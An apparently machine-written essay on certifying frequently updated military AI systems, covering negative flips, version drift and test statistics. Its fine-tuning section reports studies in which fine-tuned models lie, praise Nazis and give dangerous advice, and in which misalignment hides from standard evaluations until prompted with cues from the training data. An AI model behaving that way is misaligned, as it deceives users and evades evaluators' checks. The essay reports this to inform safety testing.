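# Can allied militaries jointly certify AI systems that keep changing?

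## What military certification is and what it assumes

Before a military puts a weapon, an aircraft or a piece of software into service, a responsible authority certifies it by formally stating that it meets specified requirements for a specified use. The tests and analysis that provide the evidence for certification are called qualification. Both practices suit things that don't change, such as a shell or a numbered software release. But the makers of AI systems often retrain them on new data, adapt them to new tasks or replace them with newer ones, sometimes within weeks, so the system in service may differ from the one that passed the tests. Each country then has to keep its own tests up to date, and allies who use each other's equipment also have to agree on whose tests count and for which version.

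### An artillery shell, from test to certificate

A 155 mm artillery round, NATO's usual heavy calibre, consists of a projectile, a fuze, propelling charges and a primer. Countries, not NATO, test and certify the combinations they buy, and each draws up its own firing tables, which gunners use to aim. Osman Tasman, a former NATO land armaments adviser, describes the tests in *The NATO Ammunition Interchangeability Challenge in the Land Domain* (European Security & Defence, 2026). Testers check that the round fits the chamber, that the projectile survives the launch, that the fuze arms properly, and that the shell lands where the crew aimed it and has the effect they wanted. They also check that heat, humidity and vibration don't make the round dangerous to store or move. The results are the qualification evidence, and the certificate is the national authority's judgement that this evidence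 is good enough for that round in that gun.

The explosive falls under separate rules, set out in NATO's *Principles and Methodology for the Qualification of Explosive Materials for Military Use* (2008). The agreement uses "qualification" for both the tests and the verdict. A national authority mostly judges a new material by comparing it with explosives that have already served well in the same role, rather than against pass marks. If satisfied, the authority issues a certificate for that role only, so an explosive approved as a booster needs a separate assessment before anyone uses it as a main charge. The approval covers one specification, made by one manufacturer at one site by one process. Nobody may assume that the old judgement still holds if any of these changes, if the source of the raw materials changes, or if the factory has lost its know-how.

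A record of this kind is a configuration baseline, the exact description of what a certificate covers. Under the US Department of Defense's *DoD Airworthiness Policy* (2013), the authority that approves an aircraft records its complete configuration and operating limits, and the armed forces must keep the aircraft to that configuration for as long as they fly it. For an AI system, the baseline would also have to list the settings and the model's weights, which are the numbers that training adjusts and that determine what the model does with an input.

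Engineers call this process test, evaluation, verification and validation, or TEVV. Verification checks a system against its specification, and validation checks that it does its job. The National Academies' *Test and Evaluation of DAF AI-Enabled Systems* (2023) describes the two separate phases in which the US Air Force has traditionally done this work. Developmental testing runs alongside design and shows whether an aircraft meets its technical requirements. In operational testing, representative crews use the aircraft under conditions as close to combat as possible. The aircraft goes to the units if it passes operational testing and back to developmental testing if it fails. The study found that this sequence had worked well for most Air Force weapons for 70 years but fails for AI.

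### Three meanings of "jointly certify"

NATO's *Standardization* (2022) defines a STANAG, or NATO standardization agreement, as a document in which member countries record that they will implement a standard, in whole or in part, with or without reservations. A STANAG binds governments to a way of working but does not certify any product.

Joint certification could therefore mean at least three things. In the weakest sense, countries agree on a common standard and each applies it at home. The explosives agreement, for example, fixes a minimum set of data, but each country keeps the right to ask for more or run its own tests before approving the material for its forces.

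Allies can also share a test campaign, or at least pool the results, and then certify separately. NATO's AOP-29 compiles results for mortars and artillery. Countries report which combinations of projectile, fuze, charge and primer they have fired safely from which gun. European Security & Defence stresses that the compilation is not a certificate. Countries often repeat tests on combinations that an ally has reported firing safely, partly because their own regulations require it. The edition in use when Tasman wrote had no data on systems fielded after the mid-1990s.

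In its strongest sense, joint certification means one certificate that every ally accepts, and NATO comes close to this for rifle and machine-gun ammunition. Two regional test centres, in Britain and the United States, run the tests set out in a common manual, as do national facilities that the centres help to certify. When a design passes, NATO's army armaments group declares it interchangeable and the design gets a NATO number. Manufacturing is also monitored, through a production sample every year or whenever production resumes.

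This works for bullets but not for shells, mainly because of cost. Testers also find open-air firings hard to replicate, and countries struggle to agree on a reference gun. There are also too many combinations of gun and ammunition to test easily. NATO staff counted more than 60,000 theoretical combinations from just five of the main artillery-producing countries. In 2022, Ukrainian gunners received guns and components from many donors and sent photographs of the parts to allied headquarters to ask which ammunition they could fire from which gun. The experts could answer if a country had tested the combination or if they could make at least a rough judgement, but sometimes they had no answer. The allies still have no common certificate for shells, which don't change from one fortnight to the next, and that is a bad sign for certifying systems that do.

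### Five premises

The certification of a fixed article rests on five assumptions. With a shell they are so familiar that people rarely spell them out.

1. Same article: what is in service is what the testers tested, or a faithful copy of it.
2. Carry-over: the test results predict what the article will do in use.
3. Rare and announced change: the article seldom changes, and whoever changes it tells those who rely on the certificate.
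4. Visible evidence: those who rely on the certificate can see what it rests on.
5. Withdrawal: an authority can take back its approval, and the article then goes out of use.

NATO's explosives agreement includes most of these. A national authority that learns of a modification must notify every authority to which it gave the original data. Partners in a joint weapons programme can request the data behind an approval. If an explosive causes problems in service, the authority should reconsider its approval where appropriate.

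Even for ammunition, the assumptions behind certification hold only roughly. Manufacturers often own the technical data and keep it from competitors, and governments can be reluctant to share lethality figures, so only part of the evidence is available.

Even before an AI system changes, its test results carry over less reliably to untested conditions than an aircraft's do. Testers check an aircraft at selected speeds and heights and interpolate between them, using a theory of how it behaves in between. *Developmental Test & Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence Enabled Systems*, from the Pentagon's Office of Developmental Test, Evaluation and Assessment, explains that machine-learning systems have no such theory. They derive their behaviour from data instead of programmer-written rules, and a small difference in input can change their output chaotically. A model that recognizes a truck at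 noon and at dusk may still miss it at four in the afternoon.

The same office goes too far when it concludes that continuous evolution has made fixed test configurations "a thing of the past". A developer can stop training a model, record its weights and ship exactly those, and civil aviation regulators are building their approach on this possibility.

### Learned AI and learning AI

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies civil aircraft, distinguished two kinds of AI in its July 2024 *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance*. "Learned" AI is trained and goes through safety assurance before anyone relies on it, and it stays fixed in operation, while "learning" AI keeps changing. For learning AI, the agency writes, "it is not possible to qualify each version", so the assurance has to cover the learning process. The FAA gave that problem a lower priority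 and expected it to remain a research topic for more than three years.

Standards writers have been just as cautious. SAE International & EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025) describes the scope of a common aviation standard for machine learning that the American and European bodies are drafting. The first issue covers only models that learn offline from labelled examples, and it excludes online learning, in which the weights change while the system operates. It also excludes functions whose failure could be hazardous or catastrophic, the top two of aviation's five levels of criticality. In August 2025 the drafters aimed to publish in June 2026. EUROCAE's *WG-114*, the working group's page, lists the standard as a draft with a target date of December 31, 2026, so civil aviation is still finishing its rules even for models that don't learn in operation.

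The FAA classifies AI by where the learning happens, not by how often the model changes. A model that its developers retrain every two weeks still counts as learned AI, as long as each version stays fixed in flight. The FAA would put every new version through safety assurance, and it concedes that this limits how often developers can update. Update frequency matters a great deal to allies, so the FAA's two classes need dividing further.

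### An invented example

Suppose that country A builds a model that recognizes vehicles in drone images, and updates it every two weeks. Countries B and C run the model on their own aircraft, with their own cameras, and want to rely on A's tests. This simple example can show how each kind of change affects the five premises.

If A stopped issuing updates, B and C would have a frozen model, one whose weights do not change in use. All five premises could then hold about as well as they do for ordinary software, except that carry-over would be weaker, as it is with machine learning in general. B and C would still have to check that results from A's aircraft apply to theirs.

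But A does issue updates, through periodic retraining. It gathers new pictures, trains a new version and replaces the old one. The National Academies committee treats this cycle of monitoring, retraining and redeployment as normal for an AI system, because conditions in the field move away from those in the training data. Each release breaks the premise of the same article. It also breaks half of the premise about change, because A can announce every update, but twenty-six updates a year are not rare. If B's test campaign takes three weeks, A will always have replaced the model by the time B certifies it.

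Suppose B now fine-tunes the model, training it further on a small, specialized set of data, in this case B's own pictures of its border region. Two different models are then in use under one name. A's certificate describes the version C still has, not B's new one, so the premise of the same article fails for B. Unless B reports the change, the premise of announced change fails for A and C. They may also be unable to see the new evidence, because B's pictures could be secret.

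A different problem arises if A built its recognizer on a general image model that it rents from a company, and the company replaces that model with a newer one. The article has then changed, perhaps without notice, even though A's engineers did nothing, and the company holds much of the evidence. Withdrawal is also less effective, because A's authority can order everyone to stop using the system but can't bring back the earlier model if the company has retired it. EASA (2026), the European Union's aviation safety agency, lists model updates among the things AI systems may be sensitive to. It suggests that authorities ask early what documentation, audit access and test evidence they will need. A country that rents its model would have to write those requirements into its contract with the supplier.

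Online learning undermines certification the most. If each of B's ten drones adjusts its weights in flight, then after a week B has ten slightly different, untested models. The premises of the same article, carry-over and announced change all fail. So does the premise of visible evidence, since there are no tests of the current models to show. B's authority can still ground the fleet or switch the learning off, but it has no single faulty version to recall.

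In the last case, the operating conditions change but the model does not. For example, C moves its drones from summer farmland to snow, or an opponent starts to cover its trucks with a new kind of netting. The weights in C's aircraft still match the certified ones exactly, so A has no change to announce, and the test records may be open to everyone. Only carry-over fails, and an inspector who compares the aircraft with its configuration baseline will find nothing wrong. The National Academies committee says that models in service are certain to meet conditions absent from their training data and will then behave in unanticipated ways. The FAA would handle such departures through the monitoring it already expects for aircraft in service.

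A ban on updates would keep the article the same, so B and C could finish their tests. It would also prevent C from retraining a model that was trained on summer fields and fails over snow. Retraining is the usual remedy for that failure, but it makes the certificate out of date.

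## How retraining and fine-tuning change a system's behavior

When country A retrains its vehicle recognizer to work over snow, the model's behavior over summer farmland will usually change too, even though nobody intends it. In conventional software, a programmer can edit the function that handles snow and leave the rest alone, but a neural network has no such function. Every image passes through the same weights, and each training step adjusts many of them to reduce the error on the examples used in that step. If those examples don't include summer fields, nothing in the step protects the model's performance there.

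Researchers can sometimes find this overlap inside a model. *The Unintended Trade-off of AI Alignment* (2025) reports that some components of language models carry information about both invented facts and harmful requests that the model should refuse. Training on a new task weakens the signals behind the invented facts and, according to the paper, weakens refusals along with them. Other researchers attribute the loss of refusals to other causes, such as the training settings.

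In the extreme case, a model gets much worse at old tasks as it learns new ones, which engineers call catastrophic forgetting. Goodman, O'Shea and colleagues (2023), in *Assurance for Deployed Continual Learning Systems*, treat it as a key risk for a US Navy system meant to track activity on carrier decks. *Backward Compatibility During Data Updates by Weight Interpolation* (2023) reports that even when a model is retrained on the old and new data together to prevent this, it gets many cases wrong that the old model got right.

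Chance also affects how a trained system behaves. Training usually starts from random weights and takes the examples in random order. *Towards Multi-Fidelity Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning-Based Systems* (2024), a paper on US defence testing, adds that different versions of software libraries also introduce randomness. *Positive-Congruent Training* (Yan, Xiong and colleagues, 2020) compared two image classifiers that differed only in their starting weights. Both got 78.3% of the test images right, but they differed on 10.4% of the images.

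This can happen because many different settings of the weights fit the same data about equally well. A test score shows that a model has one of these settings, but not which one. Two models with the same score may differ even more on images outside the test, such as trucks under a kind of netting the testers have never photographed.

### Negative flips

A negative flip is a case that the old model got right and the updated model gets wrong. Suppose A tests both versions of its recognizer on the same 10,000 images. The old model gets 9,400 right. The new one corrects 400 of the old model's mistakes but misclassifies 300 images that the old model got right, so it scores 9,500. A test report that gives only accuracy will show a modest improvement, from 94% to 95%, but not the 300 negative flips, which make up most of the new model's 500 mistakes.

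Average accuracy hides this because it reflects only the difference between fixes and breakages. The same one-point gain could come from 100 fixes and no breakages, or from 600 fixes and 500 breakages. Yan and colleagues therefore report the negative flip rate separately. They divide breakages by all test cases, which here gives 3%. Others divide by the cases the old model got right, which gives 3.2%.

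The crew may care more about the 300 breakages than the 400 fixes, because they have learned from experience when to trust the old model. If most of the 300 images show the same type of vehicle, the update has created a weakness that nobody expects.

Yan and colleagues measured negative flips on ImageNet, a public collection of labelled photographs. They trained pairs of classifiers and changed one thing at a time.

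| What changed between versions | Old error | New error | Negative flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the training run | 30.24% | 30.29% | 6.44% |
| Larger network (18 to 50 layers) | 30.24% | 25.85% | 4.89% |
| Twice the training images | 28.58% | 23.65% | 3.98% |
| Twice the categories (tested on the original ones) | 19.30% | 23.65% | 8.05% |

Retraining the same network on the same data turned more right answers into wrong ones than moving to a larger network did, and it did not improve accuracy. The third row, where the model was trained on more data, is closest to A's fortnightly retraining. The extra data made the model clearly better, but about one image in 25 went from right to wrong.

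These networks are old, but newer ones can have the same problem. Ricci, Biondi and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training*, retrained only the last layer of a more modern image model so that it could recognize 100 categories instead of 50, which produced a negative flip rate of 7.08%. Both groups used civilian photographs. The mechanism doesn't depend on what the pictures show, so a military recognizer should have negative flips too, but we can't infer how many from the rates for everyday objects.

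Testing would take less work if A could predict which cases will flip and recheck only those. Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, looked for a signal that would predict these flips in six updates of open language models, using multiple-choice, mathematics and programming questions. They tried the model's confidence in its answer and several measures of how far the old and new versions diverged. No signal worked best across all tasks and updates.

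On one large multiple-choice test, the new model's confidence was a weak guide to which answers had flipped. Across all questions, it ranked a flipped case as riskier than an unflipped one 59% to 63% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Among only the questions that the old model had got right, the figure was 82% to 85%. The figure for all questions matters more in service, because nobody there knows in advance which of the old answers were right.

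### Replacing one language model with another

A company that rents out a model may replace it with a newer version while its customers keep everything else the same. In *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments*, Yu, Zuccon and Leelanupab (2026) tested the effect of such changes across successive versions of the GPT, Gemini, Qwen and Llama families. Each model graded from 0 to 3 how relevant a passage was to a search query, and the researchers compared its grades with those of human assessors. They tried two fixed sets of instructions, one asking for the grade directly and the other asking the model to first rate how well the passage answered a list of questions.

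With the direct instructions, 28.0% of the grades went from right to wrong when GPT-5 Mini replaced GPT-4o Mini. The paper describes this as a share of the older model's correct grades, but that would be too few to explain the fall in exact agreement with the assessors, which was more than 20 points on both test collections (from 55.8% to 35.6% on one of them). The 28.0% must therefore be a share of all grades. On that reading, the newer model got wrong nearly half of the grades that the older one had got right.

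With the list of questions, the same upgrade broke only 11.5% of the grades, and overall agreement rose. So whether GPT-5 Mini was better or worse than the model it replaced depended on instructions written before it existed.

Smaller updates broke fewer grades. The update from Gemini 3.7 Flash to 3.8 Flash broke 2.3% of the grades under the direct instructions. Google released four versions, from 3.5 to 3.8, within three and a half months. Repeat runs of each Gemini model gave almost identical overall scores, so chance variation in the answers does not explain the differences between versions.

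Returning to an earlier version can also introduce errors. Moving from Llama 3 to Llama 3.1 turned 6.7% of the grades from right to wrong, but moving back did so for 21.8%, because the newer model had been right much more often. A military that reverts to the last certified version after a bad update would undo the update's improvements as well as its faults.

Newer chat models don't reliably do better than older ones on tests of trustworthiness. *The Moving Target* (2026) made 40 comparisons between successive generations of open chat models. Scores changed by 8.0 points on average, and 47.5% of the changes were declines.

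### Fine-tuning and safety behaviour

Experiments with language models suggest that fine-tuning A's model on country B's border pictures could change the rest of the model's behavior, even though fine-tuning usually involves far less data than the original training. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, a 2025 study for the Canadian AI Safety Institute, Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues fine-tuned two small open models on ordinary questions and answers unrelated to safety. They trained each combination of model and data five times, varying only the random seed, the number that fixes the random choices in training. They gave every version 440 requests that a safe model should refuse, such as writing a death threat.

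Every combination produced a model that complied with substantially more of these requests than the original did. After four passes through the same data, one version complied with 73% of the requests and another, trained with a different random seed, complied with 82%. Two allies could therefore follow the same training procedure and end up with models that differ measurably in safety.

The researchers also trained one of the models on its own answers to the same questions. Its safety declined much less, so the decline appears to come mostly from new content rather than from the training procedure itself. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) notes that the effect sometimes reaches its full size after as few as 100 harmless examples.

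By contrast, OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini complied with fewer harmful requests after fine-tuning. Fraser and colleagues suspect that OpenAI builds safeguards into its fine-tuning service. If so, customers benefit from the safeguards but cannot see what they do.

In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues reported fine-tuning GPT-4o on programming tasks whose sample answers contained security holes and no warning about them. The model learned to write insecure code, but it also praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to programming, as Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) recount in *Conditional misalignment*. A comparison model trained on secure code did not behave this way. Researchers call the effect emergent misalignment.

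Fine-tuning can make a model give misaligned answers, but the effect is inconsistent. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) report that the original study found misaligned answers 20% of the time on eight questions its researchers had selected for their interesting results, and 6% of the time on 48 questions they had fixed in advance. Schreiber and Goldstein reproduced the effect in GPT-4o, then tried 12 open models, training each one twice. Only two models showed the effect both times, and both had more than 200 billion weights. Training on reckless medical advice was more harmful and produced misaligned answers in all 12.

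Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) weaken the finding further in *An Emergent Mirage*. They also reproduced the effect but found it highly sensitive to superficial features of the training data. Researchers still dispute why such narrow training affects behavior so widely (*Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, 2026).

None of these experiments used military data. They matter for armed forces that adapt large language models, but not for those that retrain vehicle recognizers, which don't express opinions. Schreiber and Goldstein imagine, but did not test, a case in which a defence ministry trains a model to refuse less often and ends up with one that deceives its users.

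The results that should worry certifiers most come from Dubiński and colleagues' tests of models that developers might believe they had repaired. In one experiment, they mixed harmless conversations into the insecure code. Even when 90% of the training data was insecure code, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to fewer than 0.4% of the standard questions. When the researchers told it to put its answers into a small template of Python code, which resembled the training data, the rate rose to 25%. In another experiment, they added 10,000 harmless examples after the bad training, and the model still gave misaligned answers when the prompt contained such cues. The standard questions therefore failed to distinguish an unsafe model from a safe one until the researchers changed the format.

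### What compatibility costs

Developers can make an update stay closer to the old version. Copying the old model would avoid every negative flip, but it would also throw away the improvement. Yan and colleagues looked for a middle way, which they call focal distillation. During training, the new model pays a penalty for departing from the old model's outputs, and the penalty is larger on examples that the old model got right:

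penalty = (1 + 5 × [old model right]) × distance between the two models' outputs

The bracket equals 1 if the old model was right and 0 if it was wrong. The training program adds this penalty to the ordinary one for wrong answers. In the move from the 18-layer to the 50-layer network, the method cut negative flips from 4.89% to 2.90% of the images. The new model's error rose from 25.85% to 26.32%, so the developers gave up about a tenth of the upgrade's accuracy gain.

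The loss of accuracy can be much larger. When Yan and colleagues enlarged the network and doubled the training data together, the method reduced negative flips from 3.56% to 2.34% but raised the error from 23.81% to 28.56%. Averaging the outputs of 16 networks worked better. When they moved from 18 to 50 layers, averaging cut flips to 1.64% and also reduced the error, but the combined model was 16 times as large, a serious drawback on a small drone.

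More recent work has found better trade-offs between negative flips and overall error. When developers add new categories, the boundaries around the old ones tend to tighten, and the new model misclassifies images near a boundary that the old model got right. Ricci and colleagues keep those boundaries wider by using both the old model and a separately trained new one to guide training. On ImageNet, with the number of categories doubled from 500 to 1,000, negative flips fell from 9.15% to about 6%. Depending on the variant, overall error was either slightly lower than with ordinary training or 1.2 points higher. The method requires developers to train an extra model for each update, and about two-thirds of the flips remain.

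Another option is to keep the old model and send it the riskiest cases. Sheng and Lu tried this with 10% of the questions. Accuracy rose clearly, by 1.8 points, in one of the three combinations of update and test that they highlight. In the other two, the fallback prevented some flips but undid about as many of the new model's improvements, or more. This approach also requires keeping both models and knowing which warning sign to trust for each update.

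Schreiber and Goldstein found that stopping training earlier often helps avoid emergent misalignment, because most models learned the task before they began to misbehave. In five of the seven training runs where models became misaligned on insecure code, an earlier version showed no significant misalignment and had at least 90% of the new skill. Stopping earlier never worked for models trained on medical advice that was itself harmful.

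Customers who fine-tune a rented model often can't choose an earlier version because the supplier doesn't offer one. Schreiber and Goldstein instead fine-tuned GPT-4o with much smaller training steps, which removed about three-quarters of the misalignment and kept nearly all of the skill.

### Change without retraining

None of these methods helps if the weights stay the same and something else changes. The National Academies' *Test and Evaluation Challenges in Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems* (2023) points out that most fielded models don't learn in use and will give the same output for the same input. But the input varies with sensor noise, lost data, faulty equipment and the weather.

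The Navy researchers' experiment shows how sharply performance can drop on inputs unlike the training data. Goodman and colleagues trained a small network on images of digits rotated by up to 10 degrees. It recognized every digit rotated by 10 to 20 degrees, slightly outside its training, but only 22% of those rotated by 90 to 120 degrees. A tester who tried only the mild rotations would have thought the model robust. The Navy wants the technology for carrier decks, but the digits, like ImageNet's photographs, are not military data.

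The researchers could at least detect the change without knowing the right answers. They trained a second network to compress and rebuild familiar images, and it rebuilt unfamiliar ones badly. They also let the system retrain itself in use, which helped when the digits rotated slowly but made no significant difference when they rotated quickly.

Similar shifts could affect country C's drones. A new camera alters every picture, so a routine accuracy check has a good chance of revealing the problem. Camouflage is harder to detect because it changes only how the objects an opponent wants to hide look. If those objects make up a small part of the drones' pictures, average accuracy may barely change.

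A system built on a language model has more parts that can change. Its operators can rewrite the prompt (the instructions the model receives), connect a new software tool, or add documents for the system to search. Changing the prompt alone can substantially change the results. On one of Yu and colleagues' collections, GPT-4o Mini agreed exactly with the human assessors on 55.8% of passages when the prompt gave direct instructions, and on 39.0% when it used a list of questions. If a configuration baseline recorded only the weights, both versions would count as the same system.

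Providers also update rented models without changing their names, as *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) notes. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) compared answers collected under one model name in June and August. One component of the bias it measured had halved while another had stayed the same, so a single summary score could have missed the change. The paper warns that "pinned weights are not pinned behavior", because customers do not control the software a provider uses to run its model.

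*Test Before You Deploy* (2026) reports a small manual test in which a database function written with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 passed every check one day and failed one the next. One failure is weak evidence that the model changed, since a language model's output can vary from one run to another. An outside tester cannot easily tell such variation from an unannounced change to the model.

*RADE* (2026), a proposed framework for running language-model systems safely, recommends two sets of tests after every update, whether it affects the model, its tools or the documents it searches. A fixed regression set shows whether something that used to work has broken, and a fresh set shows how the system copes with changed conditions. The framework also proposes a simple measure of drift between consecutive versions:

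D = Pr[g_t(x) ≠ g_{t+1}(x)]

Here g_t(x) is the type of action that version t takes on request x, such as answering, declining, referring the request to a person or authorizing an action. D is the probability that the next version takes a different type of action. A high value calls for inspection but does not by itself mean failure, since the change may be an improvement. A low value does not guarantee that behavior stayed the same, because D ignores changes in the content of an answer. If the old version answered "truck" and the new one answers "tank", D counts no change.

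## How much old test evidence still counts after an update

When country A issues a new version of its recognizer, its authority already has test results for the old one. The most cautious course is to ignore them. IEC 61508, an international safety standard for electronic control systems, accepts a record of past use only for an identical system under identical conditions. Salako, Strigini and Zhao (2021) argue in *Conservative Confidence Bounds in Safety, from Generalised Claims of Improvement* that this may be too strict, because the old record is still relevant after a small change and such changes rarely ruin a system's reliability. However, the US Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) warns that rapid configuration changes in AI systems make it harder to generalize from particular tests.

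### If nothing carries over

A's recognizer gets about one image in twenty wrong, so no authority could hold it to a very low error rate on single images. But a drone sees a vehicle in many frames before it reports anything. Suppose the authority counts each encounter with a vehicle as one trial. A failure is a serious final error, such as reporting an ambulance as a tank or missing a tank, and the authority wants fewer than 1 failure per 1,000 encounters.

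If the true failure rate is p, a single trial succeeds with probability 1 − p, and n independent trials all succeed with probability (1 − p)^n. The authority looks for the rate at which a clean run would be only 5% likely:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or about 3/n

If a system passes every trial, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate is the rate at which that result would occur only 5% of the time. Any higher rate would produce it even less often. Three hundred trials without a failure give a bound of about 1%. Showing with 95% confidence that the rate is below 1 in 1,000 takes 2,995 trials without a failure, or about 4,740 if one of them fails.

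A gets 26 updates a year. If no test evidence carries over, each update needs 2,995 clean trials, or 77,870 a year. If five countries fly the model and each repeats the tests, they need 389,350 a year in total. If they trusted each other's results, each country could instead run 599 trials per update and pool them, provided that the differences between their aircraft and cameras didn't affect the results.

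Frequent testing also gives bad updates more chances to pass by mistake. Suppose every update sat exactly at the unacceptable limit, and each test wrongly passed 5% of such updates. The chance of at least one wrong pass in 26 updates would be 1 − 0.95^26, or about 74%. Cutting that overall chance to 5% would take roughly 6,250 clean trials per update, more than twice as many as a test with a 5% error rate needs.

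Good updates can fail too. A version with a true failure rate of 1 in 10,000, a tenth of what the authority allows, has a 26% chance of at least one failure in 2,995 trials. If all of A's updates were that good, about seven a year would have at least one failure in their trials.

Testing alone is impractical for demonstrating much lower failure rates. Aviation regulators commonly want catastrophic failures of an airliner's systems to occur less than once in a billion flight hours. By the same formula, demonstrating that would take about 3 billion failure-free hours, or more than 340,000 years on one aircraft. Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, concluded that statistical methods cannot quantify reliability at the levels such software needs. They also found that models that extrapolate from the falling failure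 rate as engineers fix faults don't avoid the excessive testing. A limit of 1 in 1,000 is far easier to demonstrate, and A could do so once, but perhaps not every fortnight.

### Testing the new version against the old

An authority that trusts the old version can limit its review to whether the update made the system worse. For systems that keep changing, *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) recommends claiming that the new version is no worse than the old one, with evidence that engineers can trace back to earlier versions.

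The efficient way to compare two versions is to run both on the same cases. In the earlier example of 10,000 images, the update corrected 400 mistakes and introduced 300 negative flips. The other 9,300 images don't affect the difference between the versions. The standard error of that difference is approximately

√(fixes + breakages) / n = √700 / 10,000 = 0.26 percentage points

so the one-point gain has a 95% margin of about half a point either way. If A had tested each version on its own separate set of images, it would have needed about 15,000 images per version to be as precise.

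The margin of error is narrower when an update changes fewer answers. With 150 fixes and 50 breakages, the same one-point gain would have a margin of less than 0.3 points. Updates trained with methods that reduce breakages, also called negative flips, therefore need less testing. Labelling can be reduced too, because people have to check only the questions on which the two versions disagree. An answer that both versions share, right or wrong, doesn't affect the difference between their scores.

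Checking only for a significant difference can mislead the authority, because a small enough test will rarely find one. In a non-inferiority test, the authority instead sets a margin, the largest decline in accuracy it would tolerate, and accepts the update only if the data rule out a larger one. Suppose the margin is half a percentage point, the two versions are equally accurate, and exactly one of them is right on 7% of images. For a 5% risk of passing an update that is worse by the full margin, and an 80% chance of passing this one, A needs about 17,300 images. If the versions differ on only 2% of images, it needs about 4,900. Halving the margin quadruples either number.

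Even with a sensible margin, small losses can add up over a year. If each of 26 updates is half a point worse than the last, every update is within the margin, but the model has lost 13 points. To prevent this, the authority can compare every update with the version it originally certified as well as with the previous one.

These comparisons provide little evidence about rare failures. To show that an update breaks fewer than 1 in 1,000 of the encounters that the old version handled correctly, A still needs to test 2,995 such encounters without a breakage. But it can replay recorded flights through the new model instead of flying them again. This works for a recognizer, because its output doesn't affect what the camera records. It works less well for a system that steers the aircraft, because a different decision would have changed what the camera recorded next.

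### Choosing and simulating cases

A random sample contains few of the cases that matter most. If ambulances make up 1% of the vehicles that B's drones meet, then 3,000 random encounters will include about 30 of them, and 30 clean trials leave room for a failure rate of up to 9.5%. A stratified test avoids this by dividing the cases into types and setting a number of trials for each. The overall failure rate is then a weighted sum:

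p = w₁q₁ + w₂q₂ + …

Here w is a type's share of encounters in service, and q is the failure rate for that type. The authority can test ambulances heavily and still work out the overall rate from their true share. It cannot cut back on trials for every type, though. Showing separately that each of ten vehicle types has a failure rate below 1 in 1,000 would take 29,950 trials without a failure.

The National Academies committee wants testers to evaluate a retrained model under both the earlier conditions and the newly observed ones. A's update for snow would therefore need a summer test as well.

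The tester can also make the test harder than real use by including more of the types of case that tend to cause failures. The failure rate is then higher in the test than in service, so judging the system by its test results is cautious. Salako and colleagues note that this works only if each type is as hard in the test as in service and the tester has correctly identified the hard types. Retraining may break the second condition, because the cases that were hard for the old model may not be the ones that are hard for the new one.

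Simulation can supply cases that are rare or difficult to photograph, and the National Academies committee recommends that the Air Force invest in it. A could generate 100,000 snowy encounters without flying a drone. But those trials would put an upper limit on the failure rate only in the simulator, and if the simulator draws snow badly, all 100,000 share the mistake. *Who Improves the Robot?* (2026) argues that simulation alone does not establish that hardware is safe, and that a release after an update needs evidence covering the intended conditions and the complete combination of components. Simulated failures are still useful for choosing what to test on real hardware.

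### Borrowing from the old version's record

An assessor can use Bayesian statistics to count the old results directly. The assessor starts with a prior, which spreads probability over the possible failure rates, and each trial without a failure shifts some of that probability towards the lower rates. If the authority then uses everything it believes about the old version as the prior for the new one, it counts the old trials as if they had been run on the new version.

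Littlewood, Salako and colleagues (2020) proved in *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced* that this shortcut is optimistic even if the assessor is certain that the new version is no worse than the old one. If the old version was very bad, the new one might be mediocre but just good enough to pass the tests, and the shortcut gives that possibility too little weight. They instead ask the assessor for a few beliefs that the evidence can support, and calculate the worst result consistent with those beliefs.

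One of those beliefs carries the whole result: the assessor's confidence, c, that the new version's failure rate is no higher than the old one's. Suppose A knows that the old version failed once in 1,000 encounters, and c is 90%. Before any new trials, the worst case is that the new version merely equals the old one if the belief is right, and fails every time if it is wrong:

expected failure rate = 0.9 × 0.001 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.1009

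Nearly all of that 10% comes from the doubt rather than the old version's record. Strigini (2025) gave a milder example in a workshop talk. If an assessor has 10% doubt about a claimed rate of 1 in 10 million, and can assume nothing better than 1 in 100 if the claim is wrong, the expected rate is about 1 in 1,000.

A few clean trials can sharply reduce the worst-case estimate of a new version's failure rate. In one of Littlewood and colleagues' examples, the assessor is 99% sure that the old version's failure rate was no more than 1 in 1,000 and 90% sure that the new version is no worse. The worst-case expected rate falls from 11% with no trials to 0.5% after 10 clean trials and 0.104% after 1,000. More clean trials can never bring it below 0.1%, because the assessor has expressed no belief that either version is better than that.

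To get past that floor, the assessor must say how likely the old version is to be much better than its limit. With a full prior of this kind and c at 90%, 100,000 clean trials supported a rate of 1.14 in 10,000. The ordinary zero-failure formula gives the same rate, at 99% confidence, after 40,394 trials. With c at 100%, 100,000 trials supported a rate of 2.63 in 100,000, for which the ordinary formula needs about 175,000. The Bayesian method therefore needed about 75,000 fewer trials than the ordinary formula with c at 100%, but about 60,000 more with c at 90%. Even this comparison favors the Bayesian method, because its figures are averages, and an average is easier to lower than a 99% bound.

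Salako and colleagues found the same reversal in an example about self-driving cars. An assessor who ignored the old version needed 75.5 million failure-free miles. An assessor who counted a short record from the old version needed more new miles than that for every claim of improvement the researchers tried, even with 95% confidence in the improvement.

More surprisingly, the old version's good record can count against the new version. *Arguing safety of an improved autonomous vehicle from safe operation* (Aghazadeh Chakherlou, Salako and Strigini, 2022) gives an example in which confidence in the new version rises until the old one has handled about 500 million demands without failure, and then declines. The assessor has assumed only that the new version is probably no worse than the old one, which leaves open the possibility that it is worse if the old one was extremely reliable. As evidence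 grows that the old version was extremely reliable, that possibility becomes more likely.

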